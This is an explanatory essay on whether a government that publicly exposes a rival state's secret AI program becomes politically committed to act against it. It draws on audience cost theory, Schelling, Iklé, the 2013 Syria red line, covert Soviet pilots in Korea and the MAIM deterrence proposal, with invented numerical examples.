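# Does exposing a rival's secret program commit the exposing government to act?

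## What audience costs are and how exposure could create them

When an intelligence service discovers that a rival state is running a covert AI project, meaning a state-backed effort to build strategically decisive AI hidden from other governments, its government can respond in several ways short of attacking the project. It can keep watching in silence, privately pressure the rival by confronting it with the intelligence, or publish what it knows. Political scientists have studied publication mostly in cases involving missiles, chemical weapons and wars, and they disagree over whether a government that publishes can comfortably do nothing afterwards.

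A government that stays silent about a rival's secret program protects its source and can decide what to do without outside scrutiny. The rival may realize that its secret is out and keep quiet too, which puts the two governments in tacit collusion, an unspoken cooperation to keep secret what both know. Pressing the rival privately gives up some of that silence for a chance to change the rival's course. Scholars disagree about how well private pressure works. According to *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2023), many believe public threats are more credible because backing down from them is politically damaging, while others expect private threats to be at least as credible.

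### Exposure, threats and red lines

Exposure is a government's deliberate publication of intelligence about a rival's secret program. The government that publishes is the discloser, and the government whose program it reveals is the exposed state. Leaks do not count because nobody in authority chose them. Ofek Riemer's *Official Public Intelligence Disclosure as a Tool of Foreign Policy* describes authorized disclosure as an old but increasingly common practice that states use to deter a rival, compel it to change course or win legitimacy for their own policy.

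Governments that disclose intelligence differ in what they plan to do next. According to NATO StratCom COE, a research center on strategic communications, American disclosures in the Cuban missile crisis and before the invasion of Iraq prepared publics at home and abroad for drastic action and possibly war. *Public intelligence as a strategic tool* contrasts the Iraq disclosures with those of the war in Ukraine, where governments published intelligence to counter disinformation and preempt the adversary's account of events. A government that publishes to justify an attack was already leaning toward attacking, so a later attack is poor evidence that publication committed it to act. The question is harder when a government publishes before deciding what to do.

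A threat is a commitment to impose a cost on a rival if it takes an unwanted step. A red line is a public statement that a named act by a rival will bring a response. *Refining MAIM*, a 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI risk nonprofit, treats the red line as the trigger and the threat as the commitment behind it. The French strategist Bruno Tertrais's definition of a red line likewise requires both a threshold and a counteraction, and PONARS Eurasia's *All Blushes of Autumn* adopts it.

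A government can expose a rival's secret program without threatening or promising to act. Suppose it releases satellite photographs and intercepted messages as evidence that the rival's military is training a very large AI model at an undeclared site. It has stated a fact without saying how it will respond. It would draw a red line if it added that it will disable the site if the rival lets AI systems there design their own successors.

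Exposing a rival's preparations and promising to respond can come so close together that they look like one act. Tertrais (2018), in *Syria*, recalls that when intelligence indicated that the Syrian army was preparing to use chemical weapons, the United States and France drew a red line and promised to respond. The army then used sarin on a massive scale in Ghouta in August 2013. Washington and Paris could have warned publicly of the preparations without promising to respond.

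### Two prices for doing nothing

An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers for taking a public position and then backing down. The idea comes from Fearon (1994), *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, which models a crisis in which this damage grows as the public confrontation continues. Leaders can make a threat more believable by issuing it in public, because retreat then becomes more damaging. Theorists call this tactic tying hands. It can end in lock-in, the point at which backing down would hurt a government more than escalating.

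In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, a critique of audience cost theory, Snyder and Borghard (2011) explain that Fearon distinguished audience costs from the ordinary loss of conceding. A leader who concedes loses whatever was at stake, and that loss is the same whether the concession comes early or late. The crisis creates further losses, including those that audiences impose.

Some invented numbers help to separate the audience cost from the loss of what was at stake. Suppose a government loses 50 by leaving a rival's program alone and 60 by acting against it, which ends the program. If the government has told nobody about the program, it will leave it alone. Now suppose that inaction after exposure adds an audience cost of 20. Doing nothing then brings a loss of 70, so acting becomes the smaller loss. No one has measured the real values. The argument about exposure is mostly about the 20: whether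 it exists, how large it is, and what the people who impose it are angry about.

Voters might be angry about either of two things. They impose an inconsistency cost when a leader says one thing and does another, whatever they think of the policy. They impose an inaction cost when a leader leaves a publicly known danger alone, whether or not anyone made a threat. In that case they want the program stopped, and would want it stopped even if their leader had never mentioned it. Chaudoin (2012) draws a similar distinction in research on international agreements, between a consistency effect, the reaction against policies that break past promises, and a policy effect, the reaction against policies that voters dislike anyway.

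Snyder and Borghard reserve the term "audience cost" for the political damage a leader suffers by failing to carry out a public threat, so they would not apply it to an inaction cost. They argue that citizens who care about national honor will resent a leader who lets a rival encroach on the country's interests, whether or not the leader made a threat beforehand. By this definition, a disclosure without a threat creates no audience cost, though it could still do the leader just as much political harm.

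A thought experiment separates the two. Imagine that a newspaper breaks the story of the rival's program before the government has said anything. If voters punish a passive government in that case as severely as they would punish a passive discloser, the whole of the 20 is an inaction cost. If they punish the discloser more, the difference looks like an inconsistency cost. (The comparison is not perfect, since an official release may also persuade more people that the danger is real.)

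The distinction between inconsistency and inaction costs matters in practice because a government can limit only the first by choosing its words. It can publish the evidence and promise nothing, or warn of unspecified consequences at an unspecified time. Snyder and Borghard observe that the public then has no clear commitment to hold against the leader. Calling on the rival to stop is riskier. Fearon counted public demands, along with threats, among the positions that are costly to retreat from. An inaction cost arises because people know about the danger, however the government words its disclosure, so the government can avoid it only while the program stays secret.

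Audiences may also punish leaders for threatening force in the first place. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, call this a belligerence cost and distinguish it from the punishment for inconsistency. A government that publishes intelligence without making a threat might hope to avoid the belligerence cost.

In real crises, it is hard to tell whether publication creates a commitment or reveals one that already exists. During the 1898 confrontation with France over Fashoda, on the Nile, the British government published its hard-line diplomatic correspondence, and observers thought this had locked it into an uncompromising position. Snyder and Borghard interpret the sequence differently, because the British public was furious as soon as it learned of the French encroachment, and hard-liners in the cabinet were pressing the more flexible prime minister, Lord Salisbury,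 before he published anything. Publication may have revealed to the French a commitment that domestic anger had already produced.

### Who imposes the cost

In most of the theory, voters are the main audience. Before exposure, they cannot punish inaction because they do not know about the rival's program. Afterwards, they can compare what the government told them with what it does, and may decide that a passive leader is unreliable or incompetent.

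Legislators and rival politicians have more means and more motive to press the government to act. They can call hearings, hold up budgets and quote the government's own assessment back at it. They may also attach a demand to a disclosure that contained none. But their support can protect a leader politically. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz, whose work Snyder and Borghard review, found that democratic leaders are generally reluctant to issue irrevocable threats unless the opposition party agrees with the policy.

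Allies that depend on the exposing government for protection may take its inaction as a sign of how it would behave in an emergency of their own. Fearon allowed for international costs of this kind but emphasized domestic ones.

Even without competitive elections, elites in the exposed state, such as members of a politburo or junta, may be able to remove a leader, and they have no obvious reason to judge a retreat more kindly than voters would. Nikita Khrushchev faced criticism at home after he withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962, and party colleagues ousted him in 1964, though they had other grievances too. This check is weaker in a personal dictatorship, where the leader controls the secret police and all appointments. A leader can slow or cancel a secret program without losing face, but after exposure the same decision can look like submission to a foreign government.

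### The MAIM proposal and its ladder

The problem arises for AI because some strategists expect governments to attack each other's most dangerous projects. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argued that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, because a state that alone possessed it might dominate the rest. Rival powers would instead threaten to sabotage each other's projects, creating a deterrence regime that the paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

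Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defended the proposal later that year in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Their example of a red line was fully automated AI research, in which a huge fleet of AI systems engineers the next generation of AI on its own. They also argued that a state that tried this might lose control of the result, giving even its allies cause for alarm.

States can enforce such a line only if they can see what their rivals are doing, and critics doubt that they can. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM proposal allows for. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, lists limited visibility and unclear red lines among the ways AI differs from nuclear weapons. Observation is hardest when a project is hidden. One intelligence service may hold the only evidence, and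 its government must decide whom to share it with.

In MAIM, the possible responses form an escalation ladder, from quiet and narrow to open and destructive. The lowest rung is espionage, which a state uses to learn how far its rival has got. The next is covert sabotage, in which agents or hackers degrade a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model. MIRI doubts that this would do much more than delay the rival, since developers monitor training closely and can go back to an earlier saved version.

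The next rung up is overt cyberattack, in which the attacker openly targets the project's computers. Kinetic attack is the physical destruction of AI infrastructure with drones, missiles or other conventional weapons. The top rung is broader hostilities, which extend to assets unrelated to AI. MIRI points out that an attack on the project is meant to make it fail, whereas an attack on other assets punishes the state for having tried. MIRI considers punishment the more dangerous basis for deterrence.

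Starting with milder measures gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether they are enough. Hendrycks and Khoja write that when other communication has failed, a government can also use a limited early attack to signal that its rival has crossed a line.

This ladder does not include public exposure. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend talks between governments, clearer red lines, and transparency and verification measures such as data center inspections. They also hold that the risk of sabotage can deter even when nobody can tell who carried it out, which leaves a public audience with little role. They discuss the public mainly as people to whom a government will one day have to justify an attack, and they expect that justification to be easy once national security experts have grasped the danger.

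Exposing a rival's secret program damages no hardware, so by that standard it is milder than covert sabotage. But a government can stop spying or sabotaging in secret without explaining itself to anyone, while it cannot take back what it has published. If inaction would then hurt the government politically, this seemingly mild step could push it toward more severe measures.

Some conclude that exposure commits the exposing government, which must act if the rival continues or be penalized for doing nothing. Others prefer silence because they fear that exposure would leave leaders on both sides without room to retreat. Riemer and his fellow political scientist Daniel Sobelman view exposure more favorably. They argue that it adds leverage, the ability to make a rival change course by leading it to expect worse consequences if it continues, though they accept that exposure can fail against a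 determined opponent.

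## The case that exposure commits the discloser to act

The argument that exposure commits a government to act is based on audience cost theory, which is about threats. If publishing intelligence commits a leader as a public threat does, a government unwilling to act against a rival's program would be wise to keep quiet about it.

### How a public crisis can trap a leader

In Fearon's 1994 model, two states dispute something both want. At every moment, each leader can attack, back down or escalate, which here means continuing the confrontation and waiting for the other side to give up. The crisis ends when one of them attacks or backs down. Waiting is risky because the audience cost of backing down rises as long as the public confrontation lasts.

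Neither leader knows how much the other dreads a war. Leaders who dread it most have reason to back down early, while the political penalty for doing so is still small, so a leader who stays in the crisis becomes steadily more believable. Talk alone would not make a leader more believable, since a bluffer can say the same words. In Fearon's analysis, rising audience costs let leaders learn whether the rival would rather settle or fight, and so whether and when it makes sense to attack.

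Özyurt (2014), in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, restates the model in a way that makes the time of lock-in easy to find. Suppose fighting is worse for a state than conceding at the start by an amount w, and the state's audience cost rises at a constant rate c. After a time t, the audience cost of backing down is c × t. The state prefers to back down while c × t is less than w and to fight once it is greater, so lock-in comes at t = w/c.

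With the invented numbers, the government loses 50 if it leaves the rival's program alone and 60 if it acts against it, so w is 10. Suppose the audience cost grows by 2 a week for ten weeks, to its full 20. After five weeks it reaches 10, and the government loses as much by doing nothing as by acting. After that, a government that began the crisis preferring to leave the program alone prefers to act, although neither the program nor the loss from attacking it has changed.

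The same arithmetic suggests which side will yield. Suppose the rival's leader also prefers yielding to fighting by a margin of 10, but answers to a weaker audience, so his penalty for yielding rises by only 1 a week. He reaches lock-in after ten weeks, the discloser after five. The discloser has no reason to retreat before week five if it expects the rival to yield then, and after week five it will not retreat at all. The rival's leader can work this out in advance, and since waiting would only increase his penalty for yielding, he yields at once. This simplest version assumes that each side knows the other is open to retreat. Fearon reaches the same conclusion in a model with uncertainty, where the side with the stronger domestic audience, typically a democracy, is always less likely to back down. Publicly known military strength and interests have no direct effect once the crisis has begun,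 because both leaders took them into account before entering it.

Uncertainty makes the trap more dangerous because each side may pass its own lock-in point before it learns that the other is serious. The two can then go to war over something neither would have fought for at the start. The exposed state also has an audience, which is one reason some people prefer silence.

Fearon also derived a hypothesis about limited probes, in which a government makes a threatening move and withdraws if the rival resists. As Snyder and Borghard summarize it, governments that answer to a domestic audience should be less inclined to try such probes because they lose more by withdrawing. If exposure works like a threat, democracies should seldom publish intelligence just to test a rival's reaction, and the rival could reasonably take publication as a sign that the discloser is ready to go further.

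Özyurt disputes one part of Fearon's result. He supposes that some leaders will never back down, perhaps because they believe domestic politicians would refuse to ratify a retreat, and that other leaders can pretend to be like them. Each leader watches the other for signs of pretense. The side with the weaker audience quits at a higher rate, because the other side, whose audience costs climb faster, will wait only if it has a good chance of an early win. If the side with the weaker audience still hasn't quit after some time, its persistence is therefore stronger evidence that it never will. When the stakes are low compared with the cost of war, or when stubborn leaders are common enough, this gain in reputation outweighs the discloser's advantage, and a demanding public becomes a handicap.

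This correction concerns who wins. The case that exposure commits the discloser requires only that backing down become increasingly damaging, which Özyurt still accepts. Together, the two accounts give a less comfortable picture than Fearon's alone, because a government with an attentive public commits itself to act and the rival still does not yield.

### Schelling and the problem of being believed

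Fearon gave mathematical form to an idea that the economist Thomas Schelling had made famous three decades earlier, that a government can make it hard for itself to back down by staking its reputation on standing firm. Students of bargaining had long noticed that negotiators sometimes took public positions that were hard to retreat from. They put this down to error or emotion, according to an essay on Schelling in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about strategy. Schelling recognized that it could be a tactic.

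The tactic is useful where a rival would otherwise doubt that a government would act. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, compared Churchill's vow to fight on the beaches with Britain's declaration of war over Poland. Nobody supposed that Churchill had reconsidered whether to defend Britain, but going to war for Poland was a policy decision, and a different government might have decided otherwise. The chapter opens by noting that no one doubts that federal troops would defend California, whereas Schelling had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France. Saying that they would did not make it true, and even if it was true, saying so might not convince anyone, so the United States had to show that it would have no choice.

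A threat to attack a rival's secret program is less credible than a threat to defend one's own territory. The program is on the rival's soil, it has not yet harmed anyone, and a cautious cabinet can always find reasons to wait another month. The rival knows this and will probably expect inaction. By exposing the program publicly, the government stakes its reputation on the outcome, which may make the rival reconsider.

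Schelling also thought that a government's reputation could be at stake without the government having chosen to risk it. Snyder and Borghard quote his remark about chicken, the contest in which two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses. He said it takes two people *not* to play, because anyone who publicly turns down the invitation has already played. A rival can continue a secret program without publicly challenging anybody, but continuing it after exposure looks like a challenge, most obviously one directed at the government that exposed it.

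### From threat to exposure

When the government publishes photographs and intercepts from the rival's undeclared AI site, its leaders' situation changes in several ways, even though they have attached no threat or demand.

A government that exposes a rival's secret program can no longer claim ignorance of it. Before the disclosure, a minister who had done nothing about the program could say, if the story ever came out, that the evidence had been weak or had not reached him. The disclosure shows that the government knew by a certain date, so opponents can ask what it has done since, or why it waited so long to speak.

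Officials who expose a program have also told people that it is dangerous, even if they never use the word. Intelligence services are reluctant to release intercepts, because the rival may work out how they got them and close the channel. People will infer that officials consider the program serious enough to justify that risk. In most cases officials will state the danger outright anyway, since a government that wants allies and voters to care has to explain why they should.

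Then a reporter asks what the government is going to do about the program. If the government says it will not allow the program to continue, it has made a threat, and Fearon's argument applies in full. If it says it plans nothing, the rival learns that it can carry on, and voters wonder why the government alarmed them. Officials usually say that all options remain open, which puts off the choice, but reporters ask again with every new photograph. This seems to me the strongest step in the argument. Officials can keep threats out of a disclosure, but they don't control the questions that follow, and few of the possible answers leave them as free as they were before.

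The published assessment also gives opponents a standard to judge the government by. If the government warned in it that the rival could automate its AI research within eighteen months, legislators can track how much of that time has passed. Each milestone the rival passes makes the warning look sounder, which makes the government's patience look worse. Inaction could then become more politically damaging over time, as audience costs grow in Fearon's model, even if neither government makes another statement.

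### What follows detection

Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, addressed a related problem in "After Detection—What?", a *Foreign Affairs* essay of January 1961. Governments were then debating how to detect violations of a future nuclear test ban, and Iklé argued that detection was not enough. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes the central passage, in which Iklé argues that whether a violator ultimately gains or loses depends on the political and military consequences of discovery. He adds that a state will cheat even if it expects to be caught, provided it thinks it can discourage, get around or absorb the reaction.

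Iklé (1960) had sorted those consequences into four kinds the year before in a RAND Corporation study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*. World opinion might turn against the violator. The injured country might respond politically. It might take military measures to restore the position it would have held without the agreement, or go beyond restoration. Iklé thought restoration alone was a poor deterrent, because the cheater keeps its gains if nobody notices or responds, and otherwise ends up roughly where it would have been without an agreement. To deter cheating, he thought, the injured country had to be visibly ready to spend more on defense and risk a more intense arms race.

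Iklé's reasoning adds the rival, and any government thinking of copying it, to the audiences that give the discloser a reason to act. While the discloser stays silent, a rival that suspects it has been caught cannot tell whether the discloser is passive, unaware of the program, or preparing to act. If the discloser publishes and then does nothing, the rival and governments running other secret programs learn that they can survive exposure. Even a leader who cared nothing for voters would therefore have a reason to act after publishing.

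But Iklé doubted that governments would actually respond. He expected an injured country to hesitate to jeopardize long-term policies that seemed more important than countering an evasion that had already occurred, and he thought world opinion was weak because people soon forget. Roberts adds that allies may find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join in punishing anyone. Governments may therefore consider a response after an exposure but lack the will to carry it out. For example, after the United States accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the Obama administration was considering economic measures and a broad range of military responses in 2015, yet took no action, at least publicly, as Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) note in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*.

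A government may also commit itself to a demand but not to using force. In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty forbade it. Two administrations insisted that the Soviets dismantle it completely and rejected every Soviet compromise, until Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in September 1989 to destroy it. Koch and her co-authors give much of the credit to American persistence, though they think the Soviet Union might have held out longer without a change of leadership. Washington could repeat its demand for six years because waiting did it little harm. A government that believes a rival is months away from decisive AI would find such patience harder to defend.

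Iklé and Koch's team also wrote about broken agreements. A treaty defines in advance what counts as a violation, and the violator has promised not to commit one. A secret AI project may break no agreement, in which case the discloser has to persuade people that the project is intolerable as well as real.

### A disclosure is not a threat

The argument is weakest where it treats disclosures like threats. A government that only releases evidence has not said it will act, so if it does nothing, any penalty it faces may be solely for inaction and not for breaking its word.

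A leader choosing between a loss of 70 and a loss of 60 may not care how political scientists classify the last 20, but the classification matters because in Fearon's model the loss from conceding the issue is fixed and only the audience cost grows. Exposure may simply enlarge the fixed loss by letting the public see what the leader is conceding. If so, the whole 20 comes with the exposure, or soon after, and then stops growing. A government that can bear it on the first day can probably bear it in the tenth week, so it is not gradually locked in.

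An inaction cost also depends on what the public wants. In Fearon's theory a leader can pay for an empty threat even if voters are lukewarm about the policy, because the retreat itself looks incompetent or dishonorable. With no threat to retreat from, voters who fear a war more than they fear the program may feel relieved when the government leaves it alone. The 20 could then shrink to almost nothing, or turn into a reward for restraint. (Some critics go further and doubt that publics punish even broken threats very much.)

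Supporters can answer that a government that exposes a program rarely avoids making threats for long, because officials have to answer questions and some will promise too much under pressure. An official warning may also persuade people who had never heard of the program that it endangers them, and so change what the public wants. Both replies are plausible, but they make the commitment depend on what officials say after publication and on how persuasive they are. A disciplined government that published dry evidence to a skeptical public would avoid most of the commitment.

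### Syria, 2012–13

The Syrian civil war involved both a red line and published evidence. Syria's chemical weapons were already public knowledge. Unclassified American intelligence reports had mentioned them for years, and in July 2012 a Syrian foreign ministry spokesman acknowledged them, saying that Syria would use them only against foreign attackers. This public knowledge had not led Washington to attack the stockpile.

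On August 20, 2012, Barack Obama told reporters that his red line was seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized." He said that would change his calculus and have enormous consequences, but he did not specify them. From then on, if American officials announced with confidence that the Syrian army had used sarin, they would also be announcing that Bashar al-Assad had crossed the president's red line.

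In the spring of 2013, after Britain, France and Israel had all pointed to signs of chemical attacks in Syria, a group of senators asked the White House for its view. The White House replied on April 25 that the intelligence agencies assessed, "with varying degrees of confidence," that the Syrian regime had used sarin on a small scale. It warned that the chain of custody of the samples was unclear and that intelligence assessments alone were not enough for such a weighty decision. Officials had good reason to be cautious, especially after the faulty intelligence on Iraq. But the wording also spared the president from having to act, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which consideration mattered more. If officials hedged partly to avoid having to act, they believed that publishing firm evidence would bind them, at least when the president had already drawn a red line.

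In June the White House raised its confidence to high and announced it would increase military support for the Syrian opposition. Officials said the president's calculus had changed, but the response fell well short of a strike.

After the sarin attack on Ghouta in August, the administration dropped its earlier caution. On August 30 it published an assessment that blamed the Syrian government with high confidence, put the dead at 1,429 and described preparations for the attack in the preceding days. The next day Obama announced that he had decided to strike but would first ask Congress for authorization. The House of Commons had just voted against British participation, polls found that more Americans opposed a strike than supported one, and Congress looked likely to refuse. Before either chamber held a full vote, Russia took up the idea that Syria should surrender its weapons. Washington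 and Moscow agreed on terms on September 14, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in October. By the following June, the last of Syria's declared stockpile was out of the country.

Supporters of the commitment argument can point out that the administration came close to a military operation that most of its public did not want, after a year in which the president had plainly hoped to stay out of the war. But the August assessment is poor evidence that publication caused this, because videos of the victims had gone around the world days earlier, and officials wrote the document to justify a strike they were already preparing.

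The commitment also did not hold. Obama had put his reputation behind a response, published the evidence and announced a decision, but he still found a way out. On September 4 he said that the world had set the red line and that the credibility at stake belonged to Congress and the international community. Two years earlier, Snyder and Borghard had listed ways leaders soften the embarrassment of a retreat, including deferring to the opinion of others and arguing that a concession by the opponent has removed the need to act. Obama used the vote in Congress for the first and the removal deal for the second. The deal also gave him something that a simple retreat would not have, which makes it harder to call the episode a failed bluff.

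Koch and colleagues advise the United States never to draw red lines it is not prepared to honor. They record that Syria used sarin again in April 2017 and carried out another major chemical attack a year later. Obama had drawn a red line but had not struck. Donald Trump had not drawn that line and had publicly urged Obama not to strike in 2013, yet he ordered missiles fired at a Syrian air base days after the 2017 attack. What a president stood to lose by striking differed between the two occasions, and that may explain their decisions better than the commitment does.

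### When the extra 20 changes the decision

In the running example, whether exposure leads the government to act depends on the cost of acting. The table varies that cost, originally 60, while holding the loss from leaving the program alone at 50 if it stays secret and 70 if it is exposed. The table also assumes that the rival continues the program either way.

| Cost of acting | If the program stays secret | After exposure | Added loss |
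|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 (for example, 40) | Acts and loses 40 | Acts and loses 40 | 0 |
| Between 50 and 70 (for example, 60) | Accepts the program and loses 50 | Acts and loses 60 | 10 |
| Over 70 (for example, 80) | Accepts the program and loses 50 | Accepts the program and loses 70 | 20 |

If acting costs less than 50, the government acts whether or not it has exposed the program. In that case, an observer who sees a disclosure followed by an attack may wrongly conclude that the disclosure forced the government to attack. Exposure changes the decision only if acting costs between 50 and 70, when the government acts against a program it would otherwise have accepted. Above 70, the government leaves the program alone either way, but loses 20 more if it has made the program public.

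Exposure therefore commits the discloser only within a band of cases, and the band is as wide as the inaction cost, or audience cost, is large. If that cost were 5 instead of 20, the band would run from 50 to 55, and a government whose cost of acting was 60 would publish, do nothing and accept the criticism. If it were 40, the band would extend to 90 and include governments with strong reasons to avoid a fight.

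Disclosure leaves the government no better off in any of the three rows. A government that was sure the rival would persist would have no reason to publish in this example, so one that publishes must hope for something the table leaves out. It may think that exposure has a fair chance of stopping the rival (how large that chance must be is a separate calculation), or that allies will join in and make action easier.

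Governments also have to publish before they know exactly how much they would lose by acting. A rival whose site has been exposed can move equipment underground or spread the work over several locations. If the discloser would then lose 75 by acting instead of 60, it moves from the middle row of the table to the bottom one. It published expecting to act if necessary, but now it prefers to accept the program and lose 70.

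Half measures also weaken the commitment. Suppose the government loses 5 by imposing sanctions, which do nothing to stop the program but satisfy the public that its leaders have responded. The government then loses 55 in all, less than the 60 it would lose by acting to stop the program. Exposure would have committed it to doing something, but the program would continue.

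## The case for silence because exposure binds the rival too

The numbers so far are based on the assumption that the rival continues its program whatever the discloser does. The discloser would gain most if the rival stopped, but exposure can make stopping look like submission to a foreign government. Some scholars conclude that governments should often keep a rival's secret, and they have found cases in which governments did.

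### Why rivals keep each other's secrets

Governments that catch a rival fighting secretly in someone else's war often say nothing. Austin Carson, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, set out a theory of why in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) and extended it in a 2018 book, *Secret Wars*. He argues that the two governments tacitly collude because both fear that a small war will become a large one, and both find it easier to prevent this while the intervention stays secret.

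Carson thinks limited wars get out of hand for two main reasons, according to *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, Winter-Levy's (2019) review of his book. Hawks at home can push a leader to retaliate harder than he wants to, and the rival's leader may then face the same pressure. Governments also misread each other, usually by assuming the worst. Secrecy helps with the first problem because hawks cannot demand revenge for something they have not heard about. It helps with the second because a government that sends forces secretly shows that it cares enough to fight but wants to avoid an open challenge.

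The government that detects those forces also sends a message by how it responds. In a 2019 interview with E-International Relations, Austin Carson said that exposing a rival that has crossed a known limit shows the rival that the exposer does not care much about the limit either, while keeping quiet shows that it does. On this view, even a disclosure without a threat can alarm the exposed state, which may conclude that the discloser has stopped trying to contain the dispute.

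Carson borrows from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to theater. Rival governments can see backstage, while their publics see only the performance. Secrecy can therefore be useful even when the rival knows everything, because the public is the audience that matters. American aid to the Afghan resistance in the 1980s was widely reported but officially unacknowledged, and Carson argues that refusing to confirm such a story still signals restraint. A government might thus have reason to say nothing official about a rival's program even after a newspaper has described it.

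Carson tested the theory on outside interventions in the Spanish Civil War, Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. According to John Schuessler, one of the reviewers in Goddard's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), the theory accounted for both the outcome and the reasoning behind it in 12 of 16 interventions. In Spain, Nazi Germany tracked the Soviet Union's covert involvement and adjusted its own to avoid provoking hawks in France and Britain.

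### Soviet pilots over Korea

Carson's most striking case is the air war over Korea. By October 1950, a few months after North Korea invaded the South, United Nations forces under American command had overrun most of the North and were approaching the Chinese border. China sent in a large army, which it called volunteers. The Soviet Union sent air crews and antiaircraft units without admitting it. Schuessler, drawing on Carson's book, puts the number of Soviet personnel at 40,000 to 70,000 and says they took part in every major air battle from late 1950 until the spring of 1953. According to Soviet records, they shot down 1,097 enemy aircraft, though wartime claims of this kind tend to be too high.

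American intelligence soon noticed the Soviet involvement. In memos from late 1951 and early 1952, analysts described a "de facto air war" over North Korea between United Nations and Soviet forces. The CIA reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were physically involved in the war and were flying more than 150 aircraft in daily combat missions. (The higher modern estimate covers the whole war.) Both superpowers' governments knew that their forces were shooting at each other less than a decade into the Cold War.

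Revealing that Soviet airmen were fighting in Korea would have embarrassed Moscow, which claimed to have no part in the war, but Washington deliberately kept it quiet. Winter-Levy writes that the American government kept the secret until it declassified a wave of intelligence documents half a century later. Carson's explanation is that Americans would have demanded retaliation against the Soviet Union, which by then had nuclear weapons, if they had learned that Soviet airmen were killing American pilots. American leaders wanted to confine the war to Korea, which was easier if the public thought the enemy was Korean and Chinese.

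If Washington had revealed the program, it would also have changed the Soviet leaders' position. While the program was secret, they could send more crews or withdraw them without anyone outside the two governments drawing conclusions. After an American announcement, they would have had to either withdraw and appear to retreat under pressure, or stay and openly defend what they had been denying.

The case is good evidence that enemies can keep a dangerous secret for each other for several years. It is weaker evidence about secret programs, partly because the United States was already fighting in Korea, so nobody could accuse President Truman of ignoring the communist threat. Jessica Weeks, another reviewer in Goddard's roundtable, notes that democratic leaders who keep quiet about a danger risk looking weak or inattentive, and that nearly all the covert interventions by democracies in the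 book accompanied a larger public one. Carson accepts that he did not develop this point at length. If the secret comes out, a government that silently tolerated a rival's program has no public war to show that it took the threat seriously.

Schuessler would not expect a war between the United States and China over Taiwan to show the same restraint. He argues that the great powers in these cases could agree to keep the fighting limited because they cared about the outcome but could accept losing. Carson confines the theory to limited wars with a plausible risk of escalation and says that secrecy in peacetime often has other motives. A government that thinks a rival's program threatens its survival may not value containment as highly as Truman's did.

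### Yielding without being seen to yield

Another argument for silence is that it makes it easier for the rival to back down. In the usual account of audience costs, a private threat is weak because nobody will punish the leader who drops it. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) models a crisis in which the government receiving the threat also has a domestic audience. Going public makes the threat more believable, but it also exposes that government's leader to greater punishment at home for giving in. In this model, a private threat that is only partly credible can be just as effective as a fully credible public one, because secrecy protects a leader who gives in to avoid an unnecessary war.

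He illustrates this with the dispute over the border between Alaska and Canada, which Britain and the United States settled in 1903. Theodore Roosevelt let British ministers know privately that he would use force to draw the line if a joint tribunal failed to agree. The tribunal's one British member then sided with the three Americans against the two Canadians. Britain could present the result as a judge's decision, which would have been much harder if Roosevelt had made his threat in a speech.

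To extend the running example, suppose the rival gains 40 if the discloser leaves its program alone and loses 80 if the discloser attacks it. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented. If the rival stops the program, it loses b, the political damage from being seen to yield. Let q be the rival's estimate of the chance that the discloser will attack if the program continues. Continuing is then worth 40 × (1 − q) − 80 × q, or 40 − 120q, and stopping is worth −b. The rival stops only if q is greater than (40 + b)/120.

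If nobody finds out that the rival yielded, the penalty for yielding is zero, and the rival stops if it thinks the chance of attack is above one third. If the penalty is 40, the chance has to be above two thirds. At 80, the rival would continue even if it were certain of an attack, because being seen to give in would hurt its leaders as much as losing the program by force.

Exposure also raises q, because a discloser that would lose 60 by acting will attack only after exposure. A rival that knew the loss was 60 would ignore a private warning and give way to a public one, so private pressure can work only if the rival is unsure how much the discloser would lose. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the loss is 40 (the discloser attacks either way), a 20 percent chance that it is 60 (the discloser attacks only after exposure) and a 40 percent chance that it is 80 (the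 discloser never attacks).

| | Private warning | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's cost of yielding (b) | 0 | 40 |
| Chance of attack, as the rival sees it | 40% | 60% |
| Chance needed to make it stop | 33% | 67% |
| What the rival does | Stops | Continues |

Exposure makes the threat more believable, but it also increases the rival's loss from yielding, which more than cancels the gain. A private warning ends the program with no loss to either side. Exposure pushes both sides past the point of lock-in, so the rival continues the program and the discloser attacks because its true loss from attacking is 60. The rival loses 80 and the discloser loses 60.

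The result depends on what the rival believes about the discloser's costs. Suppose it sees a 20 percent chance that they are 40, a 60 percent chance that they are 60, and a 20 percent chance that they are 80. A private warning then fails, because the rival sees only a 20 percent chance of attack. Exposure raises that chance to 80 percent and succeeds. The argument for silence is strongest when the rival thinks exposure would change few disclosers' decisions, either because they would attack anyway or because they would never attack.

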